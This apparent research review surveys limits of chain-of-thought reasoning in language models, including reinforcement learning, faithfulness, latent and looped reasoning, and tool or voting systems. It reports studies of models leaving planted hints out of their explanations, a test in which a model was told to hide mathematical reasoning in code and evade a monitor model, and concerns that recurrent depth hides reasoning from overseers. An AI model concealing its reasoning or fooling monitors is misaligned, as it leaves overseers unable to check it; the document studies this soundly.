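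Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding answers alone favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound chains reach the right answer more often than unsound ones. But if a fifth of the chains are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest do so 30% of the time, then 57% of the rewarded chains are still unsound. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only the outcome isn't enough to produce reasoning that others can check.

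Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models were trained too briefly. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's. Wen and colleagues say the ProRL group also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

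In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and found both effects in the same model. On most mathematics benchmarks, its pass@1 rose and its pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

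A gain at 1,024 attempts still doesn't prove that the model has learned something new. If training raises the chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, pass@1024 rises from 10% to 64%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model picks each of its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

They also used a language model to sort answers by strategy, taking 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 against 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 answers. Sixteen answers are too few to show that such a strategy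 is new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of samples that size.

### A few different choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in a chain of thought training makes the difference. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the chains, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the full gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

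The base model could thus write most of a successful solution but often made the wrong choice at a few points. This weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers to two AIME problems, but they averaged over all tokens, and a few unlikely tokens hardly affect such an average.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model could achieve the same improvement by concentrating its sampling on the chains to which it already assigned the highest probability. This helped on the easier MATH-500 problems but not consistently on the AIME. If "sharpening" means only making probable chains more probable, it doesn't explain the improvement on hard problems, at least in these small models and with this sampling method.

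The combination of the two models also kept more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't seem to require a loss of coverage, although running two models at every token takes too much compute to be a practical remedy.

### New skills from old ones

When a problem takes many steps, creating a new ability is hard to distinguish from making existing ones more reliable. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem once in about 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time, even though it could already do each step before training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning builds new chains out of sub-tasks the model can already solve.

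Models may also have to learn to combine steps, and experiments disagree on whether reinforcement learning can teach this. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* asks models to predict how a series of functions will transform a string, and reports that reinforcement learning teaches them new skills by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) uses chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. When the earlier supervised training included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes the tension with the string experiment and suggests that some examples of composition may be essential in certain settings.

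Training directly on combined problems seems more dependable. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving one required the answer to the other, then gave them chains of three.

| Parameters | Accuracy on three-part problems, trained on single problems | The same, trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
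| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the separate skills, but training on the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

The shape of a combination matters as well as its size. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers and with forms of expression not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ before lopsided ones, and stayed weak on those with the nesting on the right, such as $a-(b\div(c+d))$. This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to write $a$ before it has worked out the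 rest.

### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how accuracy grows with the compute $C$ used for reinforcement learning. Their results fit the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the accuracy at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B=2$, close to the value for the group's own recipe, twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ brings 80% of the possible gain and ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ brings 99%. More compute then achieves almost nothing.

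The group fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and results in the second half closely followed the curve's prediction. The run used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, though on newer chips.

The ceiling $A$, however, is specific to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches also raised it, as did increasing the limit on chain length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some of the levelling off may also come from the data, because more compute in these experiments meant more passes over the same problems. As training goes on, more of these problems are either too easy or still too hard to provide a signal.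 Khatri and colleagues got a higher ceiling by leaving out problems whose attempts all scored the same and permanently removing those that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

Studies from 2026 often find that accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each tenfold increase in that compute added the same amount to accuracy, and models that predicted text better after pretraining also did better after reinforcement learning. The trend can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and over a short range a straight line looks much like the middle of a saturating curve. When Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to nearly twice the compute they had used to fit the line, the run on mathematics alone stayed close to it, while the run that included programming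 began to level off.

Companies report continued gains at larger scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising steadily with the logarithm of training steps, and accuracy also rising on tasks not used in training. Meta takes this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety. But the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning, so pass@16 could miss the loss those researchers describe.

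Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a $2.6 million reinforcement learning run on a model with about a trillion parameters. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, most of them in programming, and the software replaced problems on which all attempts had succeeded or all had failed. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%. In a separate experiment, scores also rose from about 50% to 66% with three agent programs that the model had not used in training, so it had learned more than the quirks of its training software. These results show that the method still raises scores at a scale far beyond the academic experiments. Xiaomi doesn't compare the models before and after training at large numbers of attempts, so it remains unclear whether the method creates new abilities or helps the model use ones it already had.

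### Outside the training data

It is hard to know which problems are new to a model trained on much of the web. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial letter-shifting tasks. The models learned by imitation, and their written steps worked on problems like those in training but failed when the group changed the task, the length of the chain or the format of the question.

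*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used a similar design with reinforcement learning. A small transformer first learned chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, then trained with a reward only for the right final answer. It then solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off. Because the experimenters know everything the model has seen, experiments like these can establish what a training method can do, but not how often a large model with far more varied training will face problems that are unfamiliar in the same way.

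Current language models handle some kinds of novelty much better than others. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. It then passed 60–70% of tests that combined features it had learned separately, up from nearly none before training. It still scored near zero on tests that required a qualitatively different kind of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) also found accuracy near zero on most mathematics problems that needed a new strategy, and its models usually failed even to combine two skills they had learned separately. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that merging two pieces of a simulation is easier than inventing a new step in an argument.

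Training in one subject can also affect performance in others unpredictably. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) tests a much smaller kind of change. In one problem, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Only the numbers differ between versions, so the difficulty stays the same. Over at least 30 trials per version, GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Models had no such trouble with control questions, such as how many girls are in the family, so the arithmetic and the wording weren't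 the obstacle.

Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of these problems. Errors that build up over a long chain can't easily explain this variation, since the solution takes only a step or two. The variation also differs from failure on a new kind of problem, because a model that solves one version has shown that it can find the method.

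The group suspects that high scores on harder benchmarks come partly from test questions that leaked into the training data. It found that Llama 3.1 8B scored zero before training on problems of this kind and did well across the variations afterward. This shows that the network can learn the task and that leaked questions could easily hide the weakness. The reasoning models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't tell from it how much of this inconsistency remains in the leading models of late 2026.

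## Whether the written steps do the reasoning

Limits on the length, accuracy and revision of a chain of thought constrain a model only to the extent that it relies on the written text to reach its answers. If the model worked out its answers internally and the text had no effect on them, these limits would not constrain what it could solve.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model got its answer. Faithfulness matters here, but whether the model could have got the answer without writing the chain matters more. A chain can leave out the real reason for an answer and still contain a calculation that the model couldn't do otherwise.

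### Hints the models didn't mention

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an account of the experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers, so a model that switched to the hinted answer had very likely used the hint. The Japanese science site Kagaku Naruhodo Shimbun (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Claude's chains were about 1.4 times as long when they left the hint out, so it wasn't just being brief, and they often went through the options one by one as if to work out the answer.

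Unfaithful chains also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy and colleagues, 2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. These figures aren't comparable with Chen's, which cover only the cases where a hint had changed the answer.

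Both experiments used questions that a model can often answer with few or no written steps. Kurtulush found that such steps add little on factual multiple-choice tests. When a model barely needs the chain to reach its answer, it can leave the real reason for that answer out of the chain. The experiments show that models can write misleading explanations, but not that they can solve hard problems without written steps.

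OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an extreme example of a chain of thought unrelated to the answer. Astra was asked which official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything but the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, though the question only required it to recall a fact.

### Traces from the wrong problem

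Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models to find paths through mazes using chains unrelated to the problem. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps that a standard search program takes, and the path. A program can check such a trace step by step. For some models, the group replaced each trace with one unrelated to its maze.

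Models trained on the irrelevant traces found paths about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and did better on problems unlike those in training. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without making the traces more valid. Trace length was only weakly related to how much searching the problem required.

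Models trained with the traces still did better than models trained on paths alone. So in this task writing something helped, but the meaning of the text hardly mattered. These models were trained by imitation on one narrow kind of problem, though, and a network may be able to explore many branches of a maze at once.

Meaningless text can help on problems like that. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues had found no benefit from dots, but they only prompted existing models, whereas the New York group trained models to use them. Each dot gives the network one more pass, but the dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result forward. Later passes can use internal values from earlier ones, but only from lower layers, so dots let the network do more operations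 in parallel without lengthening the sequence of operations that build on one another.

In a 2025 study, also reported by Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' chains had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered accuracy. The remaining steps did affect the answers, and some of the steps with minimal effect may have been dispensable only because the chain repeated them elsewhere, as in the reflections that Kang and colleagues found almost never changed an answer.

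### Where the text is needed

On other tasks, such as the five-object shuffle, long sums and triplet matching, models did badly until they could write out intermediate results.

OpenAI's system card also reports a test of whether the words have to be about the problem. OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and told it to solve a mathematics problem on the side, hide the numerical answer in the code, and avoid detection by a second model that read its work. The problems were ones that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but the second model always detected the mathematics. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems that it usually solves when they are the only task. If these chains of thought only gave the network time or helped it recall information, Astra could have written about the programming job instead. OpenAI concludes that Astra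 probably can't hide complex reasoning in unrelated text.

A puzzle that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024 illustrates the same point on a small scale. It is a cipher in which two letters stand for the one halfway between them in the alphabet, so "oy" (letters 15 and 25) means "t" (letter 20). The solver has to find the rule from one decoded example, which o1 did in a long chain of thought. In 2026, Rohan Subramani gave the same message to Astra and Sol and told them to answer without reasoning. Both failed in all 20 attempts, even though the solution had been on the web for two years.

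### How far a model gets without a chain

The UK's AISI measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any steps, according to OpenAI's system card. It used a time horizon, which is how long a person needs to solve problems that the model solves half the time. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra.

That is nearly a ninefold increase. Subramani says the figure had previously doubled about once a year, so the jump equals about three years of progress at that rate. AISI warns that the estimate may be too high because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

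Subramani suspected the same and so made up new questions. Several involve a city whose airport is named after an inventor, and ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
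| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds one fact that the model has to find before it can look up the next. Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, but the interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. Based on 24 prompts, Subramani estimates that Astra can chain at most roughly four or five of these facts, and Sol two or three. The test is informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, and a model may sometimes guess the element without finding every fact in the chain.

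Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer a question that Astra gets wrong. So the horizon of 30.9 minutes doesn't apply to other kinds of task. A contestant may spend most of a half hour looking for an idea that a well-trained network recognises at once, and then need only a few steps to finish.

The gap between Astra's performance with and without a chain of thought is large, though no single figure measures it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, where it presumably wrote as much as it needed. Better reasoning within a forward pass should also make chains shorter, since each written step can cover more of the problem. If a step covers twice as much at the same error rate, the model can finish a problem twice as long with the same reliability. OpenAI finds that Astra tends to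 write shorter chains than Sol and seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words.

### Thoughts or mumblings

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a co-author of the maze study, objects to calling these tokens thoughts. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group argues that the name confuses people about what the models are and leads to questionable research.

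He told Quanta Magazine that the tokens are more like "mumblings". On his working hypothesis, a reasoning model does "approximate retrieval" from its training data, something between matching patterns and reasoning but closer to the former. The text it writes fills the context window with material that makes a good answer more probable, much as a person might mutter related words to bring back a memory. The words may help without describing any process. The Decoder relays two further arguments from his group. A word like "aha" is a likely continuation and no sign of insight, and a version of DeepSeek's model that mixed English and Chinese in its chains outperformed a later one trained to be readable. (Text in two languages can still mean something, so the second argument shows only that readability isn't what makes the chains work.)

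Kambhampati also finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before answering, because that is harder than guessing the solution. This is a good argument against treating the chain as a report on the network's inner workings, but a much weaker one against treating it as intermediate work toward the answer. In the addition example from Nye and colleagues, each line gives a result that the next line uses, though none describes what the network did.

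The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agree with him on many points. William Merrill, a co-author of the paper on dots, said that a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that reasoning models do better than their predecessors, but wants them to reach right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, would like a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

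Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He said that the model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the chain of thought behind its May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry. OpenAI released only a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help, so outsiders can't use it to settle the question. Bubeck also called the Apple results wrong. He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but the article gives no data for this.

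The evidence fits Kambhampati's account best where the model can retrieve the answer or find it in a single pass. On long sequential problems, models fail without the written steps or when they have to write about something else, which is hard to explain if the content of those steps doesn't matter. These are also the problems on which accuracy collapses. In the Tower of Hanoi, the answer is the list of moves, so the model has to write every move however it computes them internally.

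His objection does weaken conclusions that researchers draw from reading chains of thought. Shojaee and colleagues, for example, judged when Claude finds the right solution by where it first appears in the model's thinking. If a network can settle on an answer before writing it, Claude may have found the solution earlier. The accuracy figures don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

### Vectors in place of words

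In latent reasoning, some of the intermediate steps never become text. Normally, a model ends each pass with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It uses the vector only to choose a token, and the next pass starts from that token. One method feeds the vector back instead. GPT-2, an old and small model, has about 50,000 tokens to choose from, so each choice conveys at most 16 bits of information, far less than the vector can hold.

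Coconut, a system from late 2024, skips the choice by feeding the vector straight back in as the next input. Its developers built it by altering GPT-2 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). After some rounds, the model returns to words and gives its answer. Coconut almost always did better than a GPT-2 trained to write a chain of thought. On one logic test, both were right 98.8% of the time, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens.

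Some of the gain in results like this may come from the special training that such models also go through. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the vector steps.

### The same layers again

The other method, recurrent depth, makes each pass deeper. A group of layers processes the text, and its output goes through the same layers again before the model produces a token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* explains the computation and memory this requires, using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model. The model runs its 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation and memory for earlier tokens as 44 separate layers would, but the model only stores the parameters of 22.

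A 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters repeats a group of four layers for as many rounds as the user chooses. It also has two layers at the start and two at the end, so 8 rounds amount to 36 layers and 64 rounds to 260. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the benefit levelled off after about eight rounds, while results in school mathematics and programming improved with more. In another 2025 study that Raschka describes, repeating layers hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems.

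A looped network that runs a fixed number of rounds has a fixed depth, so the theorems about a single pass still apply to it, with a larger constant. They stop applying only if the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. For some tasks, that growth can be slow. In the five-object shuffle, for example, doubling the depth of a network that combines instructions in pairs could in principle square the length of the list it can handle.

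Feeding vectors back into the model adds depth with every step, as writing tokens does, and each step can pass on more information than a single token holds. This could reduce the number of steps and the computation that long chains require. The steps still have to run one after another, so some delay remains. Problems whose solutions take exponentially many steps remain infeasible.

Neither method prevents errors from building up, since the formula $p^T$ applies to any sequence of $T$ steps, written or not. Vectors may make this worse, because they don't force the model to commit to a definite digit, a safeguard that Nye and colleagues expected from writing. Training is also harder, because DeepSeek's method makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable, and a vector fed straight back into the network has no probability to raise unless developers add randomness. Looping adds no space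 for intermediate results, whereas a written chain leaves a record that the model can consult thousands of steps later.

### What is known about Astra

The claim that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth comes from the press. Days before the model's release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Dong Jing of the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn relays that the model passes a problem through its layers repeatedly before it produces the next word, and that OpenAI keeps the number of passes low so that the chain of thought stays visible. The technique caused alarm because developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour.

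Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that recurrent depth applies to only part of the network. He also reports that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, said they had limited its use. That would confirm that Astra uses it, but Raschka maintains that there has been no official confirmation. He still thinks it highly likely that Astra loops some of its layers.

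Raschka quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would fit either a network that runs its layers twice or an ordinary network with more layers. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so the statement gives no absolute number. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's website, attributes the models' progress without written reasoning to better pretraining and doesn't mention looping.

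Subramani isn't satisfied with that explanation, because some mechanism must let the network look up more facts in a row. He hypothesizes that looping is that mechanism. Suppose a network works out in its late layers which inventor an airport is named after, but stores what it needs next in its early layers. It can't go back to those layers in a single pass, but it can use them in a second round. Comparing Astra with Sol can't confirm this hypothesis, because the two models probably also differ in their training data and methods. Raschka thinks those differences explain most of Astra's success. He cites a September 2026 study in which looped networks needed only about 7% to 18% less training compute to predict text as well as ordinary networks that take the same compute to run.

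Doubling the depth of a pass also adds little sequential computation compared with a long chain of thought. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, up to 10,000 passes can build on one another. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to do most of its sequential work on long problems through the text it writes.

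## Tools, external checks and teams of models

Limits on written reasoning matter less when a model doesn't rely on one chain of text alone. Developers let models run programs. They also split tasks into small steps that a vote or a checker can correct, store text outside the context window or discard it, and run many copies of a model on the same problem.

| Method | Limit it removes | Limit it leaves |
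|---|---|---|
| Running code | slips in long, exact calculations | the model has to write the right program |
| Small checked steps | errors that build up along the chain | someone has to find the split, and a check can miss shared errors |
| Compacting or storing context | the size of the window and the rising cost per token | the model may lose details it needs later |
| Many agents | the time and the window of a single model | agents have to coordinate, and some work can't run in parallel |

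### Letting a program take the steps

A computer carries out a million steps as reliably as ten, so a model that writes a correct program doesn't need a tiny error rate per step. In Yiu's state-tracking test, models did far better with tools than with written reasoning alone. Code doesn't help a model that has misunderstood the problem, and a program can't determine whether a legal argument is persuasive.

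A tool can also serve as memory. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied models with fixed-size memory. Once such a model has read a problem, everything it writes depends only on the state of its memory, so it can't give more distinct answers than its memory has states. Sums of longer numbers have more possible answers, so at some length the model must fail, however long its chain of thought. A single tool call doesn't remove this limit, but repeated calls can, because they let the model store partial results externally and read them back. Malach and colleagues trained one such model to add numbers of up to five digits, with examples of how to use an external memory, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers. Its gains on the Tower of Hanoi were more modest.

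The theorem covers transformers in which every layer attends only to a fixed length of recent text, but not ordinary transformers, whose memory grows with the text. Even in the transformers it covers, the guaranteed failure may occur only on very large problems, since a memory of a million bits has enough states for sums of about 300,000 digits.

### A million moves without a mistake

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model working in one chain would have to average no more than one error in about 1.5 million moves to solve it half the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training that gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong.

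Their system, MAKER, makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new positions, which go into the next prompt. No prompt includes the rest of the history, so the prompts don't get longer, and earlier mistakes can't make new ones more likely, as they did in the running sums of Sinha and colleagues.

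For each move, the system collects votes until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability $p$, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. Any series of votes that the right answer wins contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a series that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. Every winning series has a mirror image of this kind, so

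$$P(\text{right move}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required | Wrong decisions | Chance of a faultless solution | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

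Requiring one more vote of lead adds about one call per move and reduces wrong decisions by a factor of 99. The required lead therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which gives a 99.9% chance of success at an error rate of one in a thousand.

Voting works well here because each call covers a single move. If a call had to return 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would produce a fully correct list about once in 23,000 attempts, so matching votes would take a very long time to collect.

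Splitting the puzzle hadn't helped in earlier experiments by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues or by Su and colleagues, but their models had to find the strategy themselves, and neither experiment used voting. Su's models also saw the full history of moves. In MAKER's tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, whereas Claude in the Apple experiment made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10. This suggests that working in one long text contributed to Claude's errors, though the models and procedures also differed.

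### When the votes share a mistake

Extra votes correct occasional errors, but they reinforce a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Suppose the model gets a particular move wrong in 60% of its votes. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the system picks the right one only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of four lowers this to 16%. With a lead of three, one such move limits the success rate of the whole run to 23%, and ten such moves in a run of a million would reduce it to about four in ten million.

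Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. The group reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate jumped to around 10%, apparently because the model had got stuck and was repeatedly reanalyzing the position.

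For harder cases, they suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. This would help if the trouble came from a quirk of the wording, but not if every model misunderstood the task in the same way.

### Thinking in chunks

Coding assistants usually deal with a full context window by summarising the old text. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method and trains the model to work with it. The model thinks for up to 8,000 tokens. The software then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of thinking (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model continues from there for up to 4,000 more tokens, and the software cuts again. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of thinking, although the context never holds more than about 8,000 at once.

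Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so the model has to learn to write down, before the cut, the results it will still need. In mathematics, a process is "Markovian" if its next step depends only on its present state.

Chunking reduces computation more as chains get longer. One chain of 128,000 tokens requires about 8.2 billion comparisons per attention head, while 31 chunks require about 1 billion, including rereading the carried-over text. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to think for roughly 95,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 chip with ordinary chains and seven months with chunks. Chunking can be slightly slower for short chains.

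With a limit of 24,000 tokens, the chunked model matched or outperformed one trained on ordinary chains. Beyond that limit, the ordinary model stopped improving near its training length, while the chunked one kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. The chunked model solved some 2025 AIME problems only after using up to 140,000 tokens.

Part of this gain appeared even without the new training. The starting model, a small one derived from DeepSeek-R1, levelled off at about 32,000 tokens in a single chain but improved further when the software cut its text into chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues suspect that the model, given only a short text, behaves as if it had plenty of room left and gives up less often. So at least some of the plateau in ordinary chains comes from how the text reaches the model, which a developer can change without changing the network.

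Reasoning in chunks works when the text carried from one chunk to the next can hold the problem's current state. The state of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle fits easily. In a crossword, the model has to keep the grid and every word it has found, and it loses any words it doesn't copy forward. Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords to try to make the method fail. Existing models using it stayed competitive with ordinary chains, but the test also showed the method's limits. Deleting text also doesn't correct mistakes. If a wrong result is carried over without its derivation, the model may find it harder to notice the error.

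*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the whole text outside the model's context window, as a variable in a Python program. The model's initial input contains little more than the text's length and a short extract. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece, and saves the answers in other variables. For a list of a thousand questions, the code could loop through them, calling a model to identify each one's topic, and then compare the topics with ordinary code.

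One of their tests requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list of about 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. It also scored 0.1 when another model condensed the list for it, because the task depends on every detail. When the list was stored in a variable, GPT-5 scored 58. The list fits easily into GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, so a larger window would not have helped.

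### Who finds the split?

Meyerson and colleagues told MAKER what counted as one step and which strategy to follow, to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when the model has to divide a problem itself. They gave GPT-5.2 long problems made of interdependent parts and compared the plain model, the recursive system, and the recursive system with hints on how to divide the problem.

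| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive system | Recursive system with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did far worse than the plain model until people supplied the hints. Even with the hints, two thirds of the mathematics problems remained unsolved, so splitting a problem well doesn't guarantee that the model can solve the parts.

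Letting calls make further calls can help or hurt. On the pairs test, three levels of recursion raised GPT-5's score from 58 to 76. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the score on a related test from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to programming errors that spread from one level to the next. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, found redundant calls and runaway token use.

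Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to automate how tasks are split up. In an early version, some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. The researchers report promising results on multiplying large numbers, for which people already know a good method.

### Two proofs

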